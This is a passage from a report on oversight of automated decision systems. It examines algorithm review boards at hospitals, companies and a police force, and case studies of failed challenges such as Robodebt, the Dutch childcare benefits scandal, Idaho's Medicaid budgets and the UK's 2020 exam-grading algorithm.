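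Neither law applies to the programmes described above. Federal rules largely override state regulation of Medicare Advantage, and WISeR is a federal programme, although Arizona is one of the six states where it operates.

The laws would stop an insurer from letting software refuse treatment by itself. Their effect is less clear where a clinician already signs denials, as WISeR requires and as UnitedHealth says its doctors do. Critics quoted by TechTarget doubt that a clinician's sign-off can overcome automation bias under a heavy workload. A regulator could test this by having other clinicians decide a random sample of the denied requests again, without seeing the software's output.

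Massachusetts took a different approach, according to KFF. In 2025 it required insurers in its private market to submit detailed prior authorisation data for each type of service. Analysis of the data identified services with many requests and high approval rates. The state then banned prior authorisation for a wide range of in-network care, including physical therapy and radiology for cancer patients. Patients no longer need approval for this care, so there are no denials for clinicians to review or patients to appeal.

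## Studies of oversight boards

Massachusetts could remove a whole category of denials because the state had insurers' data on many requests and the power to change the rules. An oversight board tries to combine this kind of information and power within one organisation, but it can get a system corrected only if it learns of the fault and can make someone act. Most boards meet in private, so the evidence on whether they do either comes largely from interviews, surveys and the boards' own publications.

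### Eight boards described from the inside

For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science. Eight belonged to organisations where a board reviewed algorithms. Four of these boards were in health care, two in finance, one in technology and one in government.

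Five of the eight boards could stop a tool. One decided by majority vote, one had to be unanimous, one left the decision to its co-chairs, and the two in finance decided by consensus. The other three (government, technology and one of the health boards) could not make decisions.

The boards also differed in what they reviewed and how long approval took. The finance boards and two of the health boards reviewed every algorithm, though in finance the depth of the review depended on the risk. Two boards reviewed only the documentation. Another reviewed tools only when their developers asked, so it might never review a tool whose developers saw no problem. In finance, a low-risk model could be approved almost at once and a complex one within a month. At one health organisation, a tool that worked inside the electronic patient record could take more than a year to pass a series of checkpoints.

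Almost none of the interviewees could say whether their board was working. Some counted approvals, registered tools or overdue findings, and one pointed to the lack of public failures. Two wanted to count the mistakes that reviews caught. None of these measures would show how many people had received a wrong decision, or whether the organisation had corrected those decisions. If Dana's agency judged its board by the number of tools reviewed, the board would score equally well whether or not it ever noticed the claimants with four-weekly pay.

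Thirteen of the 17 interviewees described a conflict between responsible AI and profit, and some thought governance jobs were vulnerable in a downturn. The delays a board causes are easier to see than the failures it prevents. Seven interviewees also named the monitoring of tools already in use as a challenge, and seven mentioned dealing with vendors.

Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective ways to govern AI inside an organisation. They base this on the opinions of practitioners, whom they chose as people likely to take part in this kind of work. They did not compare the errors of organisations with and without a board. Interviewees did make a plausible case against the main alternative, a single officer who approves every tool. They said that one person can decide quickly and is clearly responsible, but may lack the necessary breadth of knowledge,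 have a conflict of interest or leave.

### How three hospital systems review a tool

Some US hospitals have published their procedures, which makes them easier to examine than Hadley's anonymous boards.

At Duke Health in North Carolina, staff must register any electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. The requirement covers machine learning as well as formulas or rules that clinicians have agreed among themselves. This is sensible because a simple rule can do as much damage as a complicated model. The fault in Dana's case was a simple comparison of two monthly totals.

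At Duke, the medical school's vice dean for data science and the chief quality officer of the health system's technology division lead the Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight Committee, according to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*. Three specialised subcommittees help the committee follow each algorithm from development through testing into daily use. Each algorithm must pass checkpoints along the way. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) compares these checkpoints to regulatory stop points.

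*A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) reports that the committee had 52 models under its management. This figure measures the committee's workload and doesn't show whether it questioned any of the models or sent any back for repair.

Stanford Health Care in California assesses whether a model is fair, useful and reliable, a test it calls FURM, which includes an ethics assessment. A team first interviews the people proposing the tool to learn how it works and where it would fit into care. According to Stanford HEAL-AI, the team then speaks to eight to ten people in all, drawn from the proposers, the staff who would use the tool, and patients. A governance group that includes executives makes the final decision on deployment.

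Published accounts differ slightly on which tools need a FURM assessment. Stanford Health Care's *Enhancing Patient Care With AI*, written for patients, says that the governance group uses FURM to assess any new AI tool before the organisation adopts it. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*, a Stanford official says that some uses, such as transcribing an online meeting, don't need an assessment. The two statements are consistent if "AI tool" means one used in patient care. But then somebody has to decide which tools count before the group sees them, and a mistake at that stage could leave a risky tool unassessed.

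The fullest account of results comes from UW Health in Wisconsin. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes how the health system began with a separate working group for each tool. These groups knew their own tools well, but nobody had a view of all the tools, so the health system added a central committee.

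1. The person who wants the tool fills in the first part of a form and takes it to the committee.
2. If the committee sees a use for the tool, it sets up a subcommittee with the expertise to examine it.
3. The subcommittee tests the tool on UW Health's own patient data, asks clinicians to review the output, and checks such things as fairness and how often the tool would raise an alarm.
4. Once the tool is in use, the subcommittee keeps meeting to monitor it, and can propose an update or its removal.

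By August 2022 the committee had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications. Liao and colleagues report that some deployments replaced earlier versions, either with a retrained model or with one that predicted a different outcome. These corrections to the system came from monitoring that continued after launch.

Liao and colleagues call a tool retired only when it has done its job and is no longer needed, so the two retirements are not examples of tools being withdrawn because of errors. One model predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. The department later became so busy that it increased its regular staffing and no longer needed the prediction. Withdrawal because of errors would be a separate category, and the published counts contain no example of it. The committee may have screened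 out the bad tools beforehand, as it did with the one it declined to deploy, or some faults may have gone unnoticed.

Liao and colleagues admit that the committee may not know about every tool. A supplier can build AI into a larger product without advertising it as an algorithm, and then nobody thinks to fill in the form. The committee is also at their own institution, so an outsider's account would be useful. Such accounts are scarce for hospitals generally. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) notes that there is plenty of theory about governing clinical AI but there are few reports from people who have done it.

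### How many hospitals have a committee

Duke, Stanford and UW Health are large academic systems, so they can't be taken as typical. ASTP/ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, surveys a much wider range of hospitals about predictive AI, meaning models that estimate a risk or classify a patient. In 2024, 71 per cent of hospitals had such models in their electronic records. Of those hospitals, 66 per cent said a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating them.

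Three-quarters of the hospitals using predictive AI named more than one accountable group, and a quarter named four. Several groups may well catch more problems than one group would, but each may also assume that another is checking. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they worked through their hiring example.

Estimates of how many hospitals monitored their models in 2024 seem to conflict. ASTP/ONC gives 79 per cent, while *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* gives 58.1 per cent and treats it as a sign of systemic failure. The lower figure probably counts only hospitals that monitored all or most of their models. In the ASTP/ONC breakdown, about 58 per cent did so, and another 20 per cent monitored some or a few. Both figures would then be right, but a patient whose hospital monitors only a few of its models can't assume that the one used in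 her care is monitored.

A further 18 per cent of hospitals said they didn't know whether they monitored their models. This is a little worrying, because the survey asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. About half of the hospitals responded, and ASTP/ONC weighted the results to allow for this. Nobody inspected the monitoring that hospitals reported.

In a spring 2025 survey of 233 health systems, about 70 per cent of finance chiefs said their organisations had some process for governing AI, but only 18 per cent reported a mature programme, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* describes a smaller survey of 25 executives, 92 per cent of whom said their organisations evaluated outside suppliers' tools before using them. Some ran formal test cases with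 the supplier, while others relied on a limited pilot.

Hospitals' use of AI has also grown since ASTP/ONC asked about committees. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) put the figure at 77 per cent for 2025. Hospitals that used AI had an average of nine different uses for it. A committee that could keep up with a handful of risk scores in 2024 may have a much harder job now, and a survey that counts committees won't show the difference.

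Everson and colleagues also found that hospitals with robust local evaluation of their predictive models were more likely to be planning to adopt generative AI than to be using it already. This may mean that the most careful hospitals were waiting and that some early adopters had weaker checks.

Even a well-run committee can act only on faults that someone reports or measures. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) advises health systems to track safety events connected with AI tools and to specify who is responsible for each tool throughout its life. A nurse who overrides a bad prediction would then know where to report it. The recommendation doesn't include evidence of how often hospitals have changed a tool because of such reports.

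### Boards that can only advise

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out the choices a company faces about the board's purpose, legal form, membership, decision-making and resources. The paper focuses on companies that develop the most advanced AI and on risks to large numbers of people, but the trade-offs apply more widely.

A board's legal form involves the hardest trade-off. If the members are employees, they know whom to ask for information, but management can disband the board at any time. Members of a separate organisation can object more freely, but they may take longer to find things out because they don't know how the company works and depend on it for information.

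Schuett and colleagues write that Meta's Oversight Board is the only ethics board that can make binding decisions in practice. They call a decision binding if the board could enforce it through a contract, and even then a company that refused to comply would only be liable for breaking the contract. Hadley and colleagues' finding that five boards had power to stop a tool is consistent with this, because a board can have that power without being able to enforce it. A company can make its board's approval a condition of launching a tool, as a finance firm in Hadley's study might, but the managers who set that rule can also change it.

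Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an outside board with no such power. The 11 members held two formal meetings a year and had other contact with the company as needed. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting attended. In June 2022, Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones for use in schools without first consulting the board. Nine of the 11 members publicly resigned, which effectively ended the board after three years.

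The members had expertise and a formal role, but neither helped if the company could announce a product before consulting them. Their only remaining leverage was the threat of bad publicity. Axon put the project on hold within days of announcing it, so publicity may have achieved what the board's formal powers couldn't, though many other people also criticised the plan. The protest also ended the board. Later that year Axon set up a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products with a focus on racial equity.

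An organisation can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which decisions must go to the board and by publishing the board's advice. West Midlands Police in England comes close to this. Its data ethics committee includes people from outside the force and considers data tools that the force proposes to build or use. Its advice is not binding, but its minutes are public, so anyone can compare the advice with what the force did next.

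In 2020 the committee considered a model for predicting who would commit gun or knife violence. By then the developers had found a coding error that made the model much less accurate than they had believed. The committee advised against the model, and the police stopped developing it in that form.

The police force did what its committee advised, but it might well have dropped the model anyway because it had just learned that the model didn't work. Agreement between a force and its committee is as hard to interpret as agreement between a caseworker and a tool. Better evidence would come from cases where the force wanted to go ahead, the committee objected and the force changed its plan. Researchers can look for such cases in published minutes. By contrast, a court had to order UnitedHealth to disclose its internal AI board's work on nH Predict.

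### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, a different field from high-risk AI decision support. The comparison is useful because the board handles both individual cases and general policy, with different powers over each.

The Oversight Board's structure makes it partly independent of Meta. Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees, the trust funds a separate company, and that company contracts with the board's members. In 2023 the board had 22 members, serving three-year terms that the board could renew twice. One committee sets the criteria for choosing cases, and another proposes new members. Meta's funding and its choice of trustees limit the board's independence, but a manager who disliked a ruling couldn't simply dismiss the person who wrote it.

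The board can overturn Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta has agreed to follow these rulings. It can also recommend a change to the policy behind the decision. Meta replies to these recommendations but may decline them.

In this report's terms, the board's case corrections are binding, but Meta can choose whether to make the system corrections it recommends. A similar board at Dana's agency could order the agency to pay her rent money but could only recommend fixing the income comparison. There is a reasonable argument for this arrangement, since a ruling on one post affects Meta very little, while a new policy affects everyone who uses the platform, and a company is unlikely to let outsiders impose one. The board's influence on the system therefore depends on how many of its recommendations Meta adopts.

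The board keeps a public count of these, but the count depends heavily on how "implemented" is defined. Suppose a board makes 100 recommendations and the company responds as follows.

| Company's response | Recommendations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Carries it out in full and publishes evidence | 40 | 40 |
| Carries out part of it | 15 | 55 |
| Says it has carried it out but publishes no evidence | 20 | 75 |
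| Says it was already doing this | 10 | 85 |
| Declines | 15 | 100 |

The company could claim that it had implemented 85 per cent, and a critic could say 40 per cent, and both would have their facts right. The last group of 10 before the refusals is particularly hard to interpret. If the company really was doing these things already, the board changed nothing. If it wasn't, the category makes recommendations it didn't act on look like successes.

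A percentage also gives every recommendation the same weight, so rewording a help page counts as much as changing the software that removes posts automatically. An agency that wanted to copy this practice would do better to publish each recommendation with the reply, the evidence of any change, and the error rate before and after the change.

### The boards compared

| Board | Members | Independence | What it sees | When it is consulted | Power to stop a system | What the organisation owes it |
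|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke | Clinical, regulatory, statistical and informatics experts | Internal | A registry and evaluations of algorithms | From development onwards | Can hold a tool at a checkpoint | Registration of every relevant algorithm |
| Stanford | Executives among others | Internal | FURM assessment, including interviews with patients | Before adoption | Yes | Its approval before deployment |
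| UW Health | Clinical, technical, ethics and equity experts | Internal, with university members | Tests on the hospital's own patient data | Before deployment and during use | Yes, before deployment | Its approval before deployment |
| Axon, until 2022 | 11 people | Outsiders, appointed and paid by Axon | What Axon chose to discuss | Two meetings a year, with other contact as needed | None | No binding duty |
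| West Midlands Police | Includes people from outside the force | Advisory, with public minutes | The force's proposals | When the force proposes a tool | None | No duty to follow its advice |
| Meta | 22 people in 2023 | Separate company, funded through a trust | Disputed posts and what Meta tells it | After Meta's decision on a post | None, but can overturn the decision on a post | Compliance with case rulings and a reply to recommendations |

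Of the six boards, those with power over a whole system are all internal. The more independent boards can only advise or overturn single decisions. The six aren't a representative sample, but the pattern is what Schuett and colleagues' work would suggest, since a company gives up much more control by letting outsiders block a tool than by letting its own staff do so.

An organisation could combine the two types. An internal committee would keep the power to suspend a tool, and outside members would have the right to see the appeal records and publish their views on them. That wouldn't force a reluctant manager to act, but the manager could no longer keep the disagreement private.

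### Whether mixed membership improves decisions

Nearly everyone who writes about boards recommends members from several disciplines. Hussein and colleagues reviewed published guidance on AI in health care and collected the recommendations that at least two articles supported. One was to have a governance committee with data scientists, developers, clinicians, experts in ethics and law, and representatives of patients. Their review shows that this advice is common, but they didn't measure whether committees that follow it make better decisions.

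The argument for mixed membership is that people from different professions tend to notice different problems. A statistician might notice that a model is less accurate for one group, a nurse that the alert arrives after the shift has ended, and a lawyer that patients have a right to an explanation. Liao and colleagues credit much of UW Health's success to involving clinical, operational and technical staff together. They may be right, but UW Health had no comparable committee without this mix, so they can't separate its effect from that of good staff or generous funding.

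Hadley's interviews suggest two reasons why some disciplines on a mixed board might have little influence on its decisions. First, two interviewees whose boards had 12 or more members said that subcommittees of three or four carried out the reviews, and a group that small may include no one from the discipline needed to spot a particular fault. Second, if a board decides by majority, the engineers can outvote an ethicist every time, whereas she could block a tool by herself if the board had to be unanimous.

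The people affected by a decision are also mostly missing from the boards. Hadley and colleagues list privacy officers, clinicians, biostatisticians and managers among the members of the eight boards they studied, and the government board included people from nonprofit organisations, but patients and customers appear on none of the lists. Stanford interviews patients about each tool it assesses and records their views, but does not give them a vote.

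Researchers could test the claim by writing realistic proposals, putting known faults in some of them, and sending them to boards with mixed membership and boards drawn from a single discipline. They would then count the faults each kind of board found and the sound proposals it rejected.

The test would have to be fairly large. If single-discipline boards find 50 per cent of the faults and mixed boards find 60 per cent, researchers would need nearly 400 reviews of faulty proposals from each kind of board to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. UW Health's committee had handled nine applications when Liao and colleagues wrote about it, and Duke's had 52 models. No hospital could answer the question from its own records, but a group of hospitals could by sending the same prepared proposals to all their committees.

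## Inquiries and case studies of failed contestation

An oversight board can't fix a fault that nobody reports to it. In three of the four cases below, a system stayed in use for years although people repeatedly challenged it. In the fourth, the government withdrew the system within days. For each case, we use inquiries and court files to examine who challenged the system, who learned of the challenge, what the organisation corrected, and what kept the system running.

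### Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) began in 2015 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. It used a simple automated rule and no machine learning. It also went beyond decision support, because DHS demanded repayment from anyone who couldn't disprove the software's result. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, examined what went wrong. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people whom the inquiry had referred to it, and its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), describes how the scheme worked.

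1. The software took a person's income for the year from tax office records.
2. It divided that income equally among the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported earning in each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, DHS invited the person to show that they had not under-reported their income.
5. If they couldn't, DHS demanded the money back.

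Suppose a student earns $26,000 in six months of work, then is unemployed and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The software spreads her income evenly across the year, at $1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits, so she appears to have hidden $13,000. As in Dana's case, the mistake is in the comparison. DHS applied the method to income going back to 2010–11, so people might need payslips from several years earlier to defend themselves.

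Before the scheme began, officials at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, knew from 2014 legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The Royal Commission found that the proposal put to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging or the legal obstacle.

People appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. From 2016 its members made a series of rulings that questioned the legal basis for averaging, according to a speech by the minister Bill Shorten, whose party was in opposition while the scheme ran (Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), Terry Carney, a law professor who made some of these rulings as a tribunal member, counts 220 that found Robodebt invalid.

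A tribunal ruling is legally binding, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* explains, but each of these rulings settled only one person's debt. DHS could obey a ruling and go on averaging everyone else's income. The Royal Commission said DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" (quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*).

The government could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but it never did so in any of Carney's 220 cases. First-tier hearings were private, whereas an appeal would have made the findings public. Carney believes the government wanted to avoid this because it could have ended the scheme. The Royal Commission also found that the lack of appeals had protected DSS from bad publicity. The government avoided a public defeat by accepting the tribunal's decisions, which we would normally praise an agency for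 doing.

An appeal might not have ended Robodebt sooner, since the government could have won. But it would have made the argument known to lawyers, journalists and other people with the same kind of debt.

Even inside DHS, the rulings did not reach everyone who needed them. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a significant 2017 tribunal ruling that the debts were not legally enforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Carney adds that the government did not tell all tribunal members about the earlier rulings or mention them in later cases. Members might therefore have had to work out the legal problem from scratch.

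Appeal totals could not have replaced the tribunal's reasons, because they would have shown managers that many debts were failing but not that one method was to blame. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reports that 2,699 appeals were lodged against debts raised by Centrelink, the part of DHS that pays benefits, in the year to March 2017, and that the tribunal set aside 960 of the decisions, or 36 per cent. The figure covers all kinds of benefit debt, so it doesn't show how Robodebt appeals fared.

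The scheme also continued after an outside investigation. After heavy public criticism, DHS paused it in January 2017 to fix problems with how it ran. In April the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, concluded from bad information that it was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled him during his investigation, and that Mark Withnell of DHS had misled DSS officers in 2015 while they prepared the Cabinet proposal. It cleared the other four people it investigated. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution, because key admissions they made to it are not admissible in a criminal trial.

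The Ombudsman's conclusion shows why an oversight body needs its own access to evidence. The Ombudsman publicly cleared the method at about the time tribunal members were rejecting it in private, and DHS resumed the scheme.

Legal advice at the top of government and a case in a public court finally stopped averaging. The Commonwealth Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the method broke the law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The government later cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid what it had collected. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful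 in late 2019, and had more than 500,000 victims. Averaging therefore continued for about three years after the first tribunal rulings against it.

In the Royal Commission's preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes counts the tribunal among the institutions that failed to hinder the scheme. The tribunal did fail as an institution, but its first-tier members correctly decided the cases before them. The inquiry recommended systems for identifying and publishing important tribunal rulings, which might have made these decisions more widely known.

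### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded that parents repay childcare benefits. Its risk model treated dual and foreign nationality as signs of risk. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) summarises the case as part of a wider study.

The model scored applications for risk, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the system gave these officials no reason for a high score. They therefore lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. An official who knew only that a file was "high risk" had a reason to search it for mistakes but could not discover that the parent's nationality had contributed to the score.

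Objections and court cases did little to expose how the tax authority chose files, because they dealt with the demand for repayment. The authority often reclaimed a family's whole benefit over a small error or a missing document. The highest administrative court accepted that strict reading of the law for years and changed its position only in October 2019. A parent in court would have argued about receipts and contributions, and the judge could have ruled in her favour without asking why the authority had chosen her file.

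The harm came from both a model that selected some families unfairly and a rule that punished small mistakes severely. If nationality had been removed from the model, the families it selected next would still have faced the harsh rule. A softer rule would have reduced the damage, but foreign parents would still have been under more suspicion than others.

Parents, campaign groups and regulators all contested the system. A 2019 audit confirmed the discrimination, a parliamentary inquiry followed in 2020, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in 2021. According to Pi and colleagues, work on compensation and reform has continued since, so many families were still waiting for a remedy after the authority had abandoned the algorithm.

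### Idaho's Medicaid budgets

A public court helped to end the Robodebt scheme. In Idaho, disabled people won in court, but the state still did not replace the tool on time.

Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare used a formula to decide how much Medicaid would spend on the care of adults with developmental disabilities. These adults qualify for a place in an institution but choose to live at home or in the community. Some of them sued in January 2012 after the department cut their budgets, according to the ACLU of Idaho, which represents them in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The state claimed that the formula was a trade secret. Pi and colleagues describe how the plaintiffs avoided the secrecy claim by arguing, on procedural grounds, that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts.

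The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) recounts that the judge accepted this argument in March 2016, finding the tool so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated the participants' right to due process. He also found the letters about budget cuts inadequate and required the department to find a suitable person to help each participant before it confirmed a cut.

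Under the settlement, which the judge approved in January 2017, the department had to develop a new tool. Participants would be able to copy all their assessment information, including the assessor's scoring book, according to The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. Until the new tool was ready, anyone whose budget had been higher before the old tool came into use could return to that amount.

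That last term protected people who had never appealed, which Robodebt's tribunal rulings did not do. But the old tool was still in use, and the temporary arrangement lasted much longer than the parties had planned.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | Judge approves the settlement, with a goal of finishing the new tool in about two years |
| December 2020 | With the tool still unfinished, judge sets a deadline of June 2022 |
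| June 2022 | Department misses the deadline |
| November 2024 | Judge appoints a special master, an expert who helps the two sides carry out the settlement |
| March 2025 | Judge holds the department in civil contempt |
| 2026 | New tool still not fully in place, according to Pi and colleagues |

Two things caused most of the delay. The first was again secrecy, this time by a supplier. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had compared three assessment tools, and the department chose one. In 2021 the plaintiffs asked to see the tool's user manual. The department was willing, but the organisation that created the tool refused. When the judge ruled that participants must be able to see the manual in some circumstances, the organisation stopped working with Idaho and the department had to start again. The judge did not blame the department, because nobody in the working group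 had thought to ask about the manual.

The other cause was the set of conditions the federal Medicaid agency attached to extra pandemic funding that Idaho had accepted. According to the department, these conditions meant it would have to run the old and new tools side by side. It decided to wait until they expired in March 2024, and did not look for funds to run both tools or ask the judge for more time. The judge found the department in contempt largely for that decision, though he called the question a close one and credited the department with "serious and significant efforts".

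As a mild penalty, the department had to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one more year of monitoring. The judge refused to change the temporary budget rules, partly because he thought changing them would delay the new tool. He said federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise settlements meant to reform a state agency. He could order the department to produce a fair tool, but he couldn't design one or make a supplier cooperate.

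Delay also had political consequences. In 2022 the legislature raised pay rates for companies that provide home care. In 2026 lawmakers voted to take back part of the increase, a cut of $21.8 million a year, according to News From The States. Some argued that the increase had been meant for expanded services and a new budget tool that never arrived. The ACLU's page lists the case as "Won".

### The UK's exam-grading algorithm

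In August 2020, with exams cancelled because of the pandemic, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set A-level grades, which decide most university places in England. Pi and colleagues report that the algorithm marked down nearly 40 per cent of the grades, and that state schools suffered more than private ones. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the results "robust" and "dependable". Students protested and threatened legal action, and within days the government dropped the algorithm and used teachers' assessments instead.

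Students had some advantages that benefit claimants lack. They received their results on the same morning, so they could compare grades with friends and see a pattern that an isolated claimant would miss. They knew which organisation had set the grades, and university places depended on a quick answer. The government could also replace the grades with assessments that teachers had already submitted. DHS had no equally easy substitute for averaging, since it would have had to find out what each person earned each fortnight.

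Withdrawing the algorithm corrected the system and every student's grade at once, but the speed of the withdrawal does not prove that the new grades were more accurate. Teachers may have been generous, and nobody could check their assessments against exam results because the exams had not taken place.

| Case | Who challenged the system | Who learned of the fault early | What the organisation corrected | What kept the system running |
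|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Benefit recipients, one at a time | First-tier tribunal members and some officials | Single debts at first; all debts based on averaging after 2019 | Private hearings, no appeals, and a misled Ombudsman |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents, campaign groups and regulators | Parents saw the demands but not the model | It abandoned the algorithm; compensation is slow | Court cases about repayment that left the model unexamined |
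| Idaho | Disabled adults, together in a class action | The judge and both sides' lawyers | Budgets for the whole group, temporarily | No replacement, and weak means of forcing one |
| UK exam grades | Students, schools and lawyers | Everyone, on results day | The grades and the method together | Very little |

### What 43 disputes have in common

Pi and colleagues compared 43 disputes of this kind. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "petition" and found 296 results. They also took cases from two earlier studies and from the news. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They kept a case only if an identifiable person or group had made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, and they stopped adding cases when new ones added nothing to their categories. One researcher coded every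 case, and two others each checked half. The coder and checkers disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the checker had found more sources, and settled these by discussion.

Inquiries and case studies are useful for finding the range of ways organisations respond to challenges, but not for measuring how common each response is. A dispute has to become public to enter the sample, and an organisation that repairs its software after one complaint rarely makes the news. Suppose that people challenge 1,000 systems and organisations fix 900 of them within a month. If half of the 100 unresolved disputes reach the newspapers, but only one in 100 of the quick repairs does, the public will hear about 59 cases. Fifty of those, or 85 per cent, will be unresolved disputes, compared with 10 per cent of all challenges.

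The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because many people pay a wrongful demand and tell nobody. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans towards high-profile incidents. The four cases above have the same limitation, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate either.

The researchers group organisations' responses to a challenge under six headings. The counts below are totals of the codes in their list of cases, and one case can have several codes.

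| Response | Example | Cases out of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Justify the system | Arkansas officials called a tool that set home-care hours "much more objective" than human assessors | 20 |
| Avoid scrutiny | Idaho claimed its formula as a trade secret | 16 |
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity | 15 |
| Deny or play down the harm | The robotaxi company Cruise first left out of its account that a car had dragged a pedestrian | 15 |
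| Restrict who can complain, or where | Arkansas argued that claimants must use up its internal procedures before going to court | 9 |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed a French fine for monitoring workers and continued the practice | At least 5 |

The headings imply bad faith more often than the evidence supports. A company may deny responsibility because it isn't responsible, and one of the examples, UnitedHealth's argument that its tool only advises staff, is still before a court. Pi and colleagues also use Idaho to illustrate strategic delay, but the judge, who had presided over the case for 13 years, thought the department had worked diligently and made one serious misjudgement. It can be hard to tell from public documents whether an organisation is delaying on purpose or having difficulty.

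Five factors seemed to influence how a dispute turned out.

- *Clear harm with a clear cause.* UK students could point to a grade and to the organisation that had set it. Job applicants who accuse the software company Workday of discrimination have a harder task, because many different employers used its tools.
- *Coalitions and publicity.* Campaign groups and journalists can make it costly for an organisation to do nothing.
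- *The organisation's costs and alternatives.* Officials give up a system more readily if they have something to replace it with.
- *Enforcement.* European regulators fined the face-recognition company Clearview AI repeatedly, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.
- *How the challengers frame the problem.* Idaho's plaintiffs made progress when they argued about fair procedure instead of the formula itself.

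According to Pi and colleagues, a surplus of one factor can't make up for the lack of another, and proof of harm matters most at the start of a dispute, while enforcement matters most after a victory. The Idaho case fits this well. However, the researchers derived the five factors from the same cases the factors are meant to explain, and they already knew how each case had ended. It is easy to conclude that a harm was "clear" once somebody has won. A fairer test would be to rate the factors in disputes that have only just begun, predict the results, and check the predictions once the disputes end.

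The researchers also distinguish four levels of outcome. At the individual level, people get money or recover what they lost. At the system level, the organisation repairs or abandons the tool. At the structural level, laws, policies or the way a service works change. The fourth level covers disputes with little or no result. The first level counts as case correction, and the second and third count as system correction.

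According to Pi and colleagues, organisations often keep relief for individuals separate from changes to the system. Their clearest example is Arkansas, where in 2016 the state's tool sharply cut home-care hours for nearly half of the disabled and elderly people it assessed. The state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs and granted back pay, but resisted audits and the withdrawal of the algorithm. It replaced the tool in 2019 after losing in court, and the litigation continued until a settlement in 2023.

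Their list of cases only partly supports this claim. Seven of the 43 cases record compensation or restitution, and all seven also record a change to the system or to wider policy. If organisations often pay people to avoid changing anything, we might expect at least one case to end with payment alone. Such cases are most likely missing from the list because a dispute that ends with a quiet payment to one person seldom becomes public. Organisations may also make concessions to individuals first and change the system later, as Arkansas did when it offered the exceptions years before it changed the tool.

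The reverse is more common in the list. Organisations repaired or abandoned the system in 21 cases, and 16 of those record no compensation or restitution. In some of the 16, nobody was owed any. New Zealand's government dropped a model for predicting child abuse before using it, and Missouri published a new algorithm for deciding who qualifies for Medicaid services before launching it, which gave legal aid groups a chance to find the errors. In others, people had already been harmed when the organisation changed course. (These counts are rough. The list records Idaho's tool as abandoned, for instance, but the judge described it as still in use in March 2025.)

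A system correction may also be temporary. San Francisco banned its government's use of face recognition in 2019 after a campaign by a coalition of 26 local organisations. In March 2024 voters passed a measure that lets the police use new surveillance tools for up to a year before seeking approval.

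## Turning case outcomes into changes to the system

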